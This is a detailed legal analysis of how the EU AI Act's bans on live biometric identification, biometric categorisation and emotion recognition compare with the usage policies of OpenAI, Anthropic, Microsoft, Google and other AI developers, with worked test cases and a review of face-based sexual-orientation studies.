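The AI Act and the developers' policies treat searching for people separately from building a face database. Article 5(1)(h) of the Act restricts live face searches by police in public places, while OpenAI forbids all its customers to run such searches. Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent, by face or by other means, both live and in old recordings.

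### What Article 5(1)(h) bans

The article bans the use, but not the sale, of "real-time" remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions. The ban applies only if the use fits every part of this description. Article 3 of the Act defines the terms.

A **remote** system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This includes software that picks a commuter's face out of a crowd, but not a passport gate, where travellers take part by stopping and looking into the camera.

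A **real-time** system captures biometric data, compares them and identifies the person without significant delay. A system with a short delay still counts as real-time, so police can't avoid the ban by holding footage for a few minutes before searching it. The Act doesn't set the number of minutes at which a delay becomes significant.

A **publicly accessible space** is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether visitors need a ticket. This includes shops, stadiums and railway stations, but not websites or offices that admit only staff.

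**Law enforcement** covers the work of police and similar authorities in preventing, investigating and prosecuting crimes, including work others do on their behalf. The ban therefore doesn't apply to a department store looking for shoplifters for its own purposes, but it would apply if the store ran the same cameras on behalf of the police.

### When police may use live identification

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

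- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that allows such searches, and that law may allow fewer searches than the Act does. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and they may use it only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for.

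A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They also can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, solely on the basis of a software match.

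### Searching recorded footage

The EU AI Act classifies systems that search recorded footage for a face as high-risk, but does not ban police from using them. The Act calls such searches "post" remote biometric identification. Police who use such a system to look for a particular suspect or convicted person must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime. They may not search recordings in an untargeted way, with no connection to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

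The argument for the lighter rules is that a later search usually starts from a known event, such as a robbery at a particular shop, while a live system scans everyone who walks past. But police with a month of footage from a city's cameras could reconstruct where a protester went each day, which a single live match could not show. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

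### OpenAI's clause on live identification

OpenAI prohibits customers from using its services for "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". A copy of its policy printed on 3 October 2025 contains the same clause.

OpenAI's clause keeps most of the technical terms from the EU AI Act's ban but omits two of its limits. It does not mention law enforcement, so it applies to private companies too, and it leaves out the three aims for which the Act permits the practice. OpenAI's help page on the Act includes both limits, describing the practice as identification "for law enforcement purposes" and then covering the exceptions. The company has not explained why it left them out of the policy. It may have wanted a rule it could apply without finding out whether a customer was working for the police.

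A shop or stadium that identifies visitors as they arrive therefore breaches OpenAI's policy but not Article 5(1)(h), assuming that "public spaces" in the policy includes privately owned places open to the public. OpenAI does not define the term, and in ordinary English a privately owned shop may not be a public space. But the rest of OpenAI's phrase follows the Act so closely that the Act's wider meaning, "publicly accessible" spaces, is more likely.

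There is a good reason to restrict private operators as well. Suppose a stadium compares 60,000 spectators with the templates of 500 banned fans, using software with a false match rate of one in a million:

60,000 × 500 × 1/1,000,000 = 30

The system would wrongly flag about 30 spectators at every match. They would face the same risk of being stopped at the gate whether the club or the police ran the system.

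OpenAI's identification clause is narrower than its database clause because it covers only live identification. A shop that searched its recordings after closing time could argue that the clause did not apply. However, the policy also forbids customers to monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation, which could cover the later search. The identification clause is stricter about consent. It prohibits live identification even if the people identified have agreed, whereas OpenAI allows a face database if everyone in it has agreed.

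### Anthropic's clause from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's restriction concerns tracking and is not modelled on Article 5(1)(h). The table compares the June 2024 clause with the current one.

| | Effective 6 June 2024 | Effective 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What customers may not track without consent | Physical location, emotional state, communication | Physical location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications, associations |
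| Property, such as a car | Not mentioned | Included |
| Timing | Not mentioned | Real time, ongoing, or "through analysis of previously collected data" |
| Examples | Facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing | The same, plus monitoring in law enforcement investigations |
| Building surveillance tools | No general clause | Forbidden, if the tools are for prohibited surveillance |
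| Tracking that people have agreed to | Allowed by implication | Expressly allowed |

Two other versions took effect between these, on 26 June 2024 and 15 September 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Some of the changes to the rule may therefore date from before November 2026.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the latest changes as clarifications. It says that Claude now does longer and more independent work, and that the new examples show how the rules apply to that work. It also cites Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) on new patterns of misuse over the past year, including in surveillance. These reasons suggest that the new wording came from the company's own experience. They do not support the idea that Anthropic was adapting Article 5(1)(h), and the clause uses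 little of the Act's vocabulary.

Calling the changes clarifications is plausible for recorded data, since the 2024 clause did not limit tracking to live monitoring. The clause on building surveillance tools adds more, though it is narrower than Business Today's summary suggests. For example, a programmer can still use Claude to improve a parcel-tracking app. Even where Anthropic has only clarified its position, the changes may affect customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, points out that a company's clients or its own lawyers can now hold it to the explicit text.

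Cornelißen expects the clause to affect personnel software, security products and location services. He warns that it covers companies that search old logs or chat histories to track individuals, as well as those that track them live. He thinks a feature that analyses identifiable employees' messages needs their consent or another legal basis. Data protection law sometimes allows processing on grounds other than consent, but the tracking clause mentions only consent, so his view may be too generous to employers.

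### What counts as tracking and agreement

It is unclear whether identifying someone once counts as tracking under Anthropic's policy. The clause forbids customers to "target or track" a person by "monitoring" various things, and monitoring usually continues over time. The British tribunal that first heard Clearview's appeal drew a similar distinction between identifying people and monitoring them.

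Anthropic's clause names facial recognition as an example of what it forbids, and the most common use of facial recognition is a single search. The clause also covers previously collected data, which suggests that a customer can breach it without following anyone. The safer reading is that matching one stranger's face against a database without that person's consent breaches the clause.

A related clause forbids identifying or locating people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Working out who wrote an anonymous poem would breach it only if the customer had such a purpose, such as exposing the author to a mob.

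Anthropic does not define consent. It gives fraud detection and money-laundering checks on a bank account as examples of analysis that people have agreed to. Most account holders agree to such checks only by accepting the bank's terms, and some may not notice that they have done so. Anthropic may therefore accept a looser form of agreement than Illinois, which requires a written release for a face scan. A shop would still struggle to rely on this, because its customers have not signed anything and a notice at the door only informs them about the cameras.

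### Anthropic's guidance for agents

Anthropic announced separate guidance for agents in its 2025 *Usage Policy update*. The guidance matters here because agents can operate face search websites.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) forbids customers from having agents "use facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites". This item does not specify "without consent", although another in the same list forbids tracking people's online activities, behaviours or movements "without notification or consent". Anthropic's help centre had the same wording on 24 July, before the November policy took effect. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has revised the guidance since then.

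Taken literally, the guidance forbids some harmless tasks. An employee who had agreed to face recognition at the office door could not have an agent update her entry in the access system. An agent opening a bank account for its user could not operate the website's selfie check, even with the user in front of the camera.

There are two ways to reconcile this with the main policy. The ban may be deliberately absolute, because an agent on a face search website usually can't tell whether the person in the photograph agreed. Or Anthropic may have meant only surveillance, the term in the heading above the list. The second reading fits better with the introduction, which describes the items as examples of how the usage policy applies. An example should not forbid more than the rule itself, and the current policy expressly allows tracking with consent.

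A customer with signed consent forms therefore has a good argument that its agent may use face recognition. Asking Anthropic first would still be sensible, since it decides whether to suspend the account. Anthropic could resolve the question by adding two words to the guidance.

### The other developers

According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, an earlier version of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI terms barred every user from identifying or verifying people from their faces. Microsoft's current approval requirement for face recognition is looser, and its current code has separate restrictions for police.

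Google forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent and does not single out live identification. Its separate rule on biometrics depends on local law. A customer whose face recognition complies with that rule could still breach the tracking rule by using the results to follow someone without their consent.

Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids collecting or inferring private or sensitive information about people, including their identity, unless the user has obtained the right to do so under applicable law. This is broad enough to include face recognition, but whether a particular use is allowed depends largely on local law, as it does under Google's biometric rule.

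Compiling a file on a stranger's movements could breach Mistral's general privacy rule, but it is unconfirmed whether Mistral has a specific clause on biometric identification. It is also unconfirmed whether xAI's August 2026 policy has one. xAI's January 2025 policy forbade violating a person's privacy but did not mention biometrics.

### Four test cases

The table shows how Article 5(1)(h) and the two most detailed policies apply to four situations. In each, the person or company has no special agreement with the developer.

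| Situation | Article 5(1)(h) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone unlocks for its owner's face | Not banned, because this is verification | Identification clause does not apply | Allowed |
| A shop compares everyone who enters with a watchlist | Not banned, unless the shop acts for the police | Forbidden | Forbidden without the shoppers' consent |
| A journalist identifies a soldier from a photograph | Not banned, because the search is neither live nor for law enforcement | Identification clause does not apply; the general privacy rule might | Probably allowed, but not with an agent on a face search website |
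| A blind user asks who is in the room | Not banned | Allowed at home; apparently forbidden in a public space | Allowed if the people identified have agreed; otherwise doubtful |

#### Unlocking a phone

Face unlock on a phone is not a remote system, because the owner has stored a template of her own face and holds up the phone to use it. The phone may also scan her brother's face without his consent if he picks it up. But the scan shows only that he is not the owner, which is hard to describe as tracking him.

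Microsoft has the strictest rule in this case, since a company would need approval to build the unlocking feature with Microsoft's AI services. The other developers' policies allow the feature if the owner has chosen to use it.

#### A shop watchlist

Suppose a supermarket in Lyon keeps templates of 40 suspected shoplifters and scans 2,000 visitors a day. That is 80,000 comparisons a day, so at a false match rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag someone about every 12 or 13 days. False matches are therefore a weaker objection here than at the stadium. The stronger objection is that the shop scans 2,000 people a day to look for 40 suspects who may never have been convicted of a crime.

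Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act does not apply as long as the shop acts on its own behalf, but the GDPR's rules on biometric data do. OpenAI's clause forbids the system outright, while Anthropic's forbids it without consent, which the 40 suspects are unlikely to give.

The results differ more if the shop waits until evening and searches the day's recording. OpenAI's identification clause no longer clearly applies, but Anthropic's still does because it covers previously collected data. Anthropic's policy also forbids building tools for this purpose, so the shop can't avoid it by having Claude write the software and running it on the shop's own computers.

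#### A journalist and a soldier

A reporter might want to identify a soldier photographed standing over the bodies of civilians. Article 5(1)(h) does not cover this search, and OpenAI's clause on live identification does not apply to photographs. OpenAI's general rule on private information could apply, and the policy has no exception for journalism. But a soldier's name and unit may not count as private, especially if he has published them himself.

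Anthropic's exemption for journalism does not cover work that serves a prohibited purpose. Those purposes include tracking a person without consent, so on a strict reading the exemption has no effect. A more sensible reading is that it protects reporting but not surveillance done in the name of reporting. The reporter could then identify the soldier for an article about the killings, but could not follow his family's movements for months. Identifying him might still breach the separate rule on collecting biometric data without permission.

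The way she searches also matters. Telling an agent to upload the picture to a face search website breaches the literal wording of Anthropic's guidance. If she instead asks Claude what the badge on his sleeve means and which units were in the town that week, she may find him without using biometrics. That method also gives her evidence to check, which is important because naming the wrong man could endanger him.

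#### A blind user

A blind man wearing glasses with a camera might ask an assistant who is in the room. The assistant needs stored templates of his friends' faces to name them. In his home, neither Article 5(1)(h) nor OpenAI's identification clause applies, because the space is not open to the public. OpenAI's database clause would still require his friends' consent to store their templates.

OpenAI's clause appears to forbid the same request in a café, because the glasses would identify people live, at a distance and without their active involvement. The clause has no exception for consent, so his friends' agreement would not help. The rule therefore denies him information that a sighted customer could get by looking up.

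Anthropic's policy is more favorable to him, because his friends can consent. It also permits "consumer apps where a user has opted in", but he probably can't opt in on behalf of the people he is looking at. Even an app that names only friends has to scan the strangers in the café to rule them out. If the app deleted those scans immediately and reported only the friends, it would pose little risk, and it is hard to see what Anthropic or OpenAI would gain by forbidding it.

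Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that in 2023 OpenAI held back face recognition in ChatGPT because some jurisdictions require consent for biometric data. An assistant can describe a room without identifying anyone, for example by saying that two people are sitting near the window and one is waving. The user then knows where to walk but has to ask the people who they are.

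## Clauses on sorting people by their biometric data

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans biometric categorisation that infers certain traits, including race and sexual orientation. Anthropic's clause on the subject follows the article almost word for word. OpenAI's clause is much broader, and Google doesn't have one.

### What Article 5(1)(g) bans

The article bans AI systems that analyse each person's biometric data and categorise them by inferred race, political views, union membership, religious or philosophical convictions, sex life or sexual orientation.

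The ban covers only inferences drawn from a person's body. According to the European Commission, it applies to software that claims to deduce someone's religion from their face or tattoos, but not to software that relies on a headscarf, a cross or social media activity.

The Commission also says the ban doesn't cover sorting people by skin or eye colour, which may be hard to separate from race in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum questions how the ban will apply to systems that avoid an explicit inference but allow similar outcomes. For example, a nightclub camera could pick out dark-skinned visitors for extra checks without recording anyone's race, but the visitors would be treated much as if their race had been recorded. The club could still be breaking discrimination law.

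The word "individually" excludes systems that describe a whole group without analysing each person in it. Few systems work that way. Software normally estimates the ethnic make-up of a crowd by classifying each face and adding up the results. The Commission gives such "attribute estimation" as an example of individual categorisation, while the Future of Privacy Forum lists it among the systems that fall outside the ban. The Commission's view fits the technology better, because the software classifies each visitor to a museum by ethnicity even if the museum keeps only the day's totals.

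The GDPR allows companies to process sensitive data with explicit consent, but Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no such exception. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the Future of Privacy Forum wants guidance on cases that the GDPR permits and the AI Act bans. The Commission says the ban further limits what data protection law allows. This is the more natural reading, because an exception to one prohibition doesn't exempt a company from another.

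### Labelled datasets and ancillary features

Article 5(1)(g) does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

Developers can use the labelling exception to check training data for bias. A hiring tool trained on data in which one ethnic group did badly may reject members of that group. Its developers can't easily find the problem without knowing who belongs to which group. The Commission says the Act's rules for high-risk systems may require them to label the data.

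The only example in the Act's explanation of the exception, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 30*, is sorting images by hair or eye colour. A strict court could therefore read the exception more narrowly than the Commission does, though an exception that excluded labelling by race would be of little use against racial bias.

The Act's definition of a biometric categorisation system contains a separate exception for features that are both "ancillary to another commercial service" and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. An online shop's filter that lets customers try on glasses can qualify, because the filter has no use apart from the shop. A social network's feature that guesses users' politics from their photographs to target political adverts does not qualify, because there is no technical need for it.

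The exception probably matters more for the Act's other rules on categorisation than for this ban, because a filter for trying on glasses doesn't infer anyone's religion or politics.

### Anthropic's clause, phrase by phrase

Anthropic lists biometric categorisation among its prohibited surveillance uses.

| Element | Article 5(1)(g) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing on the market, putting into service "for this specific purpose", or use | "Utilize models as part of" a system |
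| System | "biometric categorisation systems" | "any biometric categorization system" |
| People | "categorise individually natural persons" | "categorizing people" |
| Basis | "based on their biometric data" | "based on their biometric data" |
| Inference | "to deduce or infer" | "to infer" |
| Traits | Race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life, sexual orientation | The same traits in the same order |
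| Labelling of datasets | Exempt, if lawfully acquired | No specific exemption |

The list of traits is strong evidence that the wording comes from the Act. Trade union membership is an unusual trait to infer from a face, and an American company writing its own list would probably not have included it. The order of the traits also points to the Act. The GDPR's list of sensitive data puts trade union membership after religious and philosophical beliefs, and Recital 30 of the AI Act puts race after them. Of the three texts, only the Act's article lists the traits in the same order as Anthropic.

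Anthropic's policy of June 2024 already had this list. Anthropic has not named the Act as its source, and it may have taken the list second-hand. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which predates Microsoft's current code, has the same traits in the same order. Whether Anthropic took the list directly or second-hand, the wording almost certainly originated in the Act.

Leaving "individually" out of Anthropic's clause changes little. Without that word, the clause could in theory prohibit software that labels a whole crowd as supporters of one party without examining anyone in it, but the policy's exemption for aggregated analysis could permit such software.

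Anthropic's policy differs more from the Act on consent, because its exemption for analysis that people have consented to also covers categorisation. A dating app in Canada could apparently use Claude to guess users' religion from their selfies if those users had asked for it. The Act would ban the same feature in the EU, where Anthropic's general rule against breaking the law would forbid it too. Anthropic has moved away from the Act since its June 2024 policy, which did not contain this exemption.

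The phrase "as part of" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers code that Claude writes. If Claude writes a categorisation program that then runs without Claude, Claude is arguably not part of the system. However, Anthropic's rule against building surveillance tools probably covers this case.

### Testing a dataset for racial bias

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its face verification rejects black customers more often than white ones. It has 10,000 lawfully acquired photographs but no record of anyone's race, so it asks a general-purpose model to label each photo by race. It then compares the false non-match rates for the two groups.

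The Commission reads the Act's labelling exception as allowing this. Anthropic's clause seems to forbid it, because the model would infer people's race from their faces. The bank could reply that it only wants group averages, which would make the work aggregated analysis. Anthropic's response would depend on whether it sees labelling by race as the purpose or only as a step towards checking for bias. The bank has the better argument, since Anthropic also forbids discrimination and the test would help to prevent it. An explicit exception like the Act's would settle the question.

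Microsoft includes the Act's exception for labelling, but the next clause may cancel it. That clause forbids customers from inferring sensitive attributes such as race and makes no exception for labelling. OpenAI's usage policy has no labelling exception.

A bank could avoid the problem by asking volunteers to state their own race. This would also give it a better test. Suppose the software fails to match 6 per cent of black customers and 2 per cent of white ones, the groups are the same size, and the model mislabels 20 per cent of each. The bank would then measure these rates:

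Labelled black: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%

Labelled white: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%

The gap would appear to be 2.4 percentage points instead of 4, so the labelling errors would hide part of the bias.

### OpenAI's broader clause

OpenAI forbids customers from evaluating or classifying people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". It gives social scoring, profiling and "inferring sensitive attributes" as examples. The wording has not changed since the October 2025 version.

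The clause combines two of the Act's bans. Its language about evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour is closer to Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, than to Article 5(1)(g). But the Act bans social scoring only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. OpenAI leaves out this condition and replaces the Act's list of traits with the undefined term "sensitive attributes".

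OpenAI probably does not intend its clause to ban ordinary evaluation of people, though read literally it would stop a football coach from using ChatGPT to compare players' strengths. Elsewhere, the policy forbids automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review, which implies that customers may use OpenAI's models to help evaluate people if someone checks the result. The examples also suggest a narrower aim, but OpenAI does not say how profiling differs from ordinary evaluation.

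OpenAI's clause also applies when no biometric data are involved. A political campaign that guessed voters' religion from their shopping would fall outside Article 5(1)(g) but breach OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* repeats the clause in a note below a list of campaign activities that includes assessing which voter should receive which message.

OpenAI's help page on the AI Act restates Article 5(1)(g) but describes the exception poorly, as covering categorisation based on "lawfully acquired data sets in a context such as authorized law enforcement", with no mention of labelling or filtering. A customer could wrongly conclude that inferring someone's religion is legal as long as the photograph was obtained lawfully.

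### Microsoft, Google and the other developers

Microsoft's current code contains the Act's full list of traits. It may also go further, because it forbids customers to use biometric data "to categorize people or to deduce or infer" those traits. Read literally, this would ban sorting people by any physical feature, even height, because the first "or" separates "categorize people" from the listed traits. Microsoft probably didn't intend this, since the next clause allows customers to infer hair colour and age range. The older Azure code introduced the list with "such as", so it could also cover traits that weren't listed.

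Google's policy has no clause on categorisation. As with face databases, whether a use is allowed depends largely on local law, so sorting faces by presumed religion would breach the policy in the EU but might not in a country that allows it. Using the results to harass people would breach the policy anywhere.

The sensitive-information rule in Meta's Llama policy covers health and demographic information, so it includes many of the traits in the Act and some that the Act omits. Whether it prohibits a particular use again depends on local law. It is unconfirmed whether Mistral's or xAI's current policy has a clause on biometric categorisation.

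### Age, sex, disability and health

The ban in Article 5(1)(g) doesn't cover age, sex, disability or health, so it doesn't prevent a shop from using an advertising screen that guesses a passer-by's age and sex.

Such systems may still be high-risk. The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". The Commission describes this category by reference to Article 9(1) of the GDPR, which covers health but not age or sex. But the annex is part of the law and its wording is broader. EU discrimination law protects both age and sex, so a system that infers either one probably counts as high-risk too.

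The table shows how the Act and three policies treat a private company that infers each trait from faces without special permission or people's consent.

| Trait | AI Act | Anthropic's categorisation clause | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Banned | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sex | Allowed, probably as high-risk | Not covered | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Age | Allowed, probably as high-risk | Not covered | Probably forbidden | Exact age forbidden, age range allowed |
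| Disability or health | Allowed, as high-risk | Not covered | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |

Anthropic's other rules fill some of these gaps. Anthropic forbids discrimination based on gender or disability, so a shop could not use Claude to identify women and charge them more. It also restricts the collection of health data without permission. A shop that only counted male and female visitors would probably not breach either rule.

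### The evidence on reading sexual orientation from faces

*Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images* (Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to infer one of the listed traits. Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white people from an American dating site. They inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners that person was looking for, and half the people were gay. An existing face recognition network computed a template of each face, and a simple statistical model learned to predict orientation from the templates.

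Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model correctly picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time. For women, the figure was 71 per cent. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women. Human judges were correct 61 per cent of the time for men and 54 per cent for women.

The method would be less reliable than these percentages suggest in a real population, where gay men are a minority. Wang and Kosinski gave the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. Of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay, 47 were gay and 53 were straight. The model missed the other 23 gay men.

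Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might shape both faces and sexual orientation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell (2018) disputed this in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in their use of make-up, glasses and facial hair. Seven yes-or-no questions, mostly about appearance, distinguished lesbian from straight women about 70 per cent of the time, almost as often as Wang and Kosinski's model did from one photograph. The model might therefore have learned how people present themselves on dating sites.

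John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) repeated the work with 20,910 new dating photographs. His neural network was right 68 per cent of the time for men and 77 per cent for women, so women were now easier to classify than men. A model given only heavily blurred faces still reached 63 and 72 per cent, which suggests that colour and brightness carry some of the information. But his models' predictions held up when the same person changed their make-up, glasses or facial hair, which is evidence against the simplest version of the critique. Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from the shape of the face.

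Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang controlled for appearance more carefully in a later study of political views, *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation...* (2024). They photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions and no make-up or jewellery. After accounting for age, sex and ethnicity, they found a correlation of 0.22 between the software's predictions and people's political orientation. That explains about 5 per cent of the variation (0.22² ≈ 0.05), far too little to tell how a particular person votes.

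The studies support the claim that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation. They provide much weaker evidence that bone structure reveals it, and none of them shows that software could reliably pick out gay people in a crowd.

### Why a ban does not depend on accuracy

If the software works, it can expose something a person has chosen to keep private. An ordinary photograph could endanger a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality. Wang and Kosinski presented their work as a warning about this risk.

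Even if the software doesn't work, it can harm people by leading an official or employer to wrongly believe they are gay. The errors may also follow stereotypes and mostly affect people who look or dress differently from those around them.

The Commission applies Article 5(1)(g) to systems that "claim" to deduce race from a voice or religion from a face, whether or not they can. Because the ban doesn't depend on accuracy, it covers products that don't work but that customers believe in, and it doesn't become harder to defend as the software improves.

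This also helps explain why trade union membership is on the list, although no well-known study shows that it can be inferred from a face. EU data protection law already treats it as sensitive because people can lose jobs or face persecution over it. An employer who wrongly identified a worker as a union member could still dismiss her.

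## Clauses on emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's clause is similar, but it is less clear whether it covers written text. Anthropic's clause applies in every setting, although it now allows medical and safety uses and analysis that people have agreed to.

### What Article 5(1)(f) bans

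The ban covers AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The European Commission interprets emotions broadly, to include anger, shame and amusement, and also applies the ban to inferring intentions. A company can't avoid the ban by claiming that its software detects an angry "attitude".

Software that only records an expression falls outside the ban. A television station may count how often its presenters smile, but it may not use software to conclude that they are happy. Pain and fatigue are physical states, so detecting them isn't emotion recognition either. The distinction between recording an expression and inferring an emotion offers employees limited protection, because a manager who receives a daily count of someone's smiles can still infer how that person feels.

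The workplace includes shops, vehicles and video calls, and the ban protects job applicants and volunteers as well as employees. Education includes vocational courses and admissions tests. The Act singles out these two settings because workers and students have little power to refuse.

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using certified medical devices, and checking staff for burnout or depression doesn't count as medical use. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer may measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not use the results to judge their work. The employer should also first consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

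Member states can protect workers further. Freshfields gives the example of a national law that bans emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### Why written text falls outside the ban

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't contain the word "biometric". The Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data because Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition systems that way. The Act's high-risk and transparency rules use this definition, and the Commission argues that the ban should have a similar scope. Otherwise, an employer that analysed the mood of its workers' emails would break the law, while a shop that analysed its customers' emails would not be running a high-risk emotion recognition system.

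The European Commission's guidelines read the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education as covering only inferences from biometric data. Recital 44, which explains the ban, supports this reading because it describes the harm of inferring emotions from such data. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could reasonably decide that lawmakers wanted a wider rule, since the ban doesn't use the Act's defined term "emotion recognition system", which is limited to biometric data. A wider rule would also cover text such as emails, which can reveal a worker's unhappiness as clearly as a frown.

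Biometric data includes behaviour, such as typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's anger from how they hit the keys, but not software that infers it from the words in a message. Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't require biometric data to be capable of identifying anyone, so a heartbeat can count even if thousands of people have a similar one.

The EU's directive on platform work, which member states must apply from December 2026, forbids platforms from using automated monitoring to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it prevents a delivery company from analysing its couriers' messages, as well as their voices, for signs of emotion.

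### OpenAI's clause and messages between staff

OpenAI forbids customers to infer "an individual’s emotions in the workplace and educational settings", unless they need to do so for medical or safety reasons. Its 2025 policy had the same wording.

Suppose an employer uses ChatGPT to read staff messages each week and rate each employee's frustration. The Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as not covering this, but OpenAI's clause does cover it if its words have their ordinary meaning, because frustration is an emotion and the employer is inferring it at work.

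The better reading is that the ratings breach the policy but not the Act. The employer could reply that OpenAI modelled the clause on the Act and meant to adopt the same limits, and the similar wording makes this plausible. OpenAI may have left out "biometric" only because the article does. But OpenAI uses the word in two neighbouring clauses, so it could easily have added it here. A customer in Ohio also has no reason to look in European guidelines for the limits of an American company's policy.

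That reading would also cover an employee who asks ChatGPT whether his manager sounds annoyed in an email, because he is asking about an individual's emotions in the workplace. OpenAI is unlikely to object to this, and a clause about monitoring workers and students would better express the apparent aim. The word "individual's" leaves more room for summarising an anonymous staff survey, as long as the model doesn't rate each person.

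It is also unclear whether OpenAI's clause protects customers who are in someone else's workplace, such as shoppers queuing in a supermarket, and OpenAI has not addressed the question. The Commission settles the equivalent question under the Act by allowing systems aimed at customers, as long as employees are not tracked too.

### How Anthropic's clause changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) restricted tracking people's location, behaviour and communication, but not their emotions. In June 2024 Anthropic forbade tracking a person's "emotional state" without consent. A separate clause banned building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions. It had no exceptions, so it would have stopped a hospital from using Claude in a tool that detects distress in patients who can't speak.

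| | Article 5(1)(f) | OpenAI | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Work and education | Work and education | All | All |
| Biometric data only | Yes, according to the Commission | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Medical or safety exception | Yes | Yes, when necessary | No | Yes |
| Exception for consent | No | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic now forbids systems that "infer emotions of a natural person, except for medical or safety reasons". The 2024 clause referred to "people's emotions"; "natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company. Both the new term and the exception appear in Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, so the revised wording almost certainly comes from the Act, though Anthropic has not named it as the source. The Act's ban applies only in work and education, a limit Anthropic did not adopt.

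Anthropic added the exception to the policy between June 2024 and November 2026. The September 2025 version is the most likely candidate, because Anthropic cited "regulatory developments" when it announced that version, and Article 5 had taken effect earlier that year. But the announcement doesn't mention emotion recognition, so the date is unconfirmed.

Anthropic removed the ban on tracking someone's "emotional state" in a separate change. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted the phrase under a section title that differs from the one in the June 2024 policy, so Anthropic evidently kept it through at least one revision, but it is missing from the November 2026 text. The removal probably makes little difference to customers, because the clause on inferring emotions remains and the tracking clause still covers biometrics and communications.

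#### Whether "interrogation" came from Parliament's draft

When Anthropic announced the original ban in May 2024, it gave the example of "use cases like interrogation". The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 would have banned emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The final Act left out law enforcement and border management.

There is little evidence that Anthropic took its example from that debate, though it could have. Parliament's ban didn't mention interrogation, and Anthropic's clause didn't list any of the draft's four settings. Interrogation is also an obvious example for a section on criminal justice and surveillance, where Anthropic had put the clause, and police were using lie detectors long before either text existed.

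### The other developers

Microsoft bars customers from inferring emotions from physical or behavioural signs such as facial expressions and speech patterns. This is close to the Act's restriction to biometric data, and sorting written complaints by tone appears to fall outside Microsoft's ban.

Microsoft had its own reasons to restrict emotion recognition before the Act became law, whatever the source of its current wording. In June 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the Azure Face features that inferred emotions from photographs. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. The company said that experts disagreed about what emotions are, and that inferences about them might not hold across regions and groups of people.

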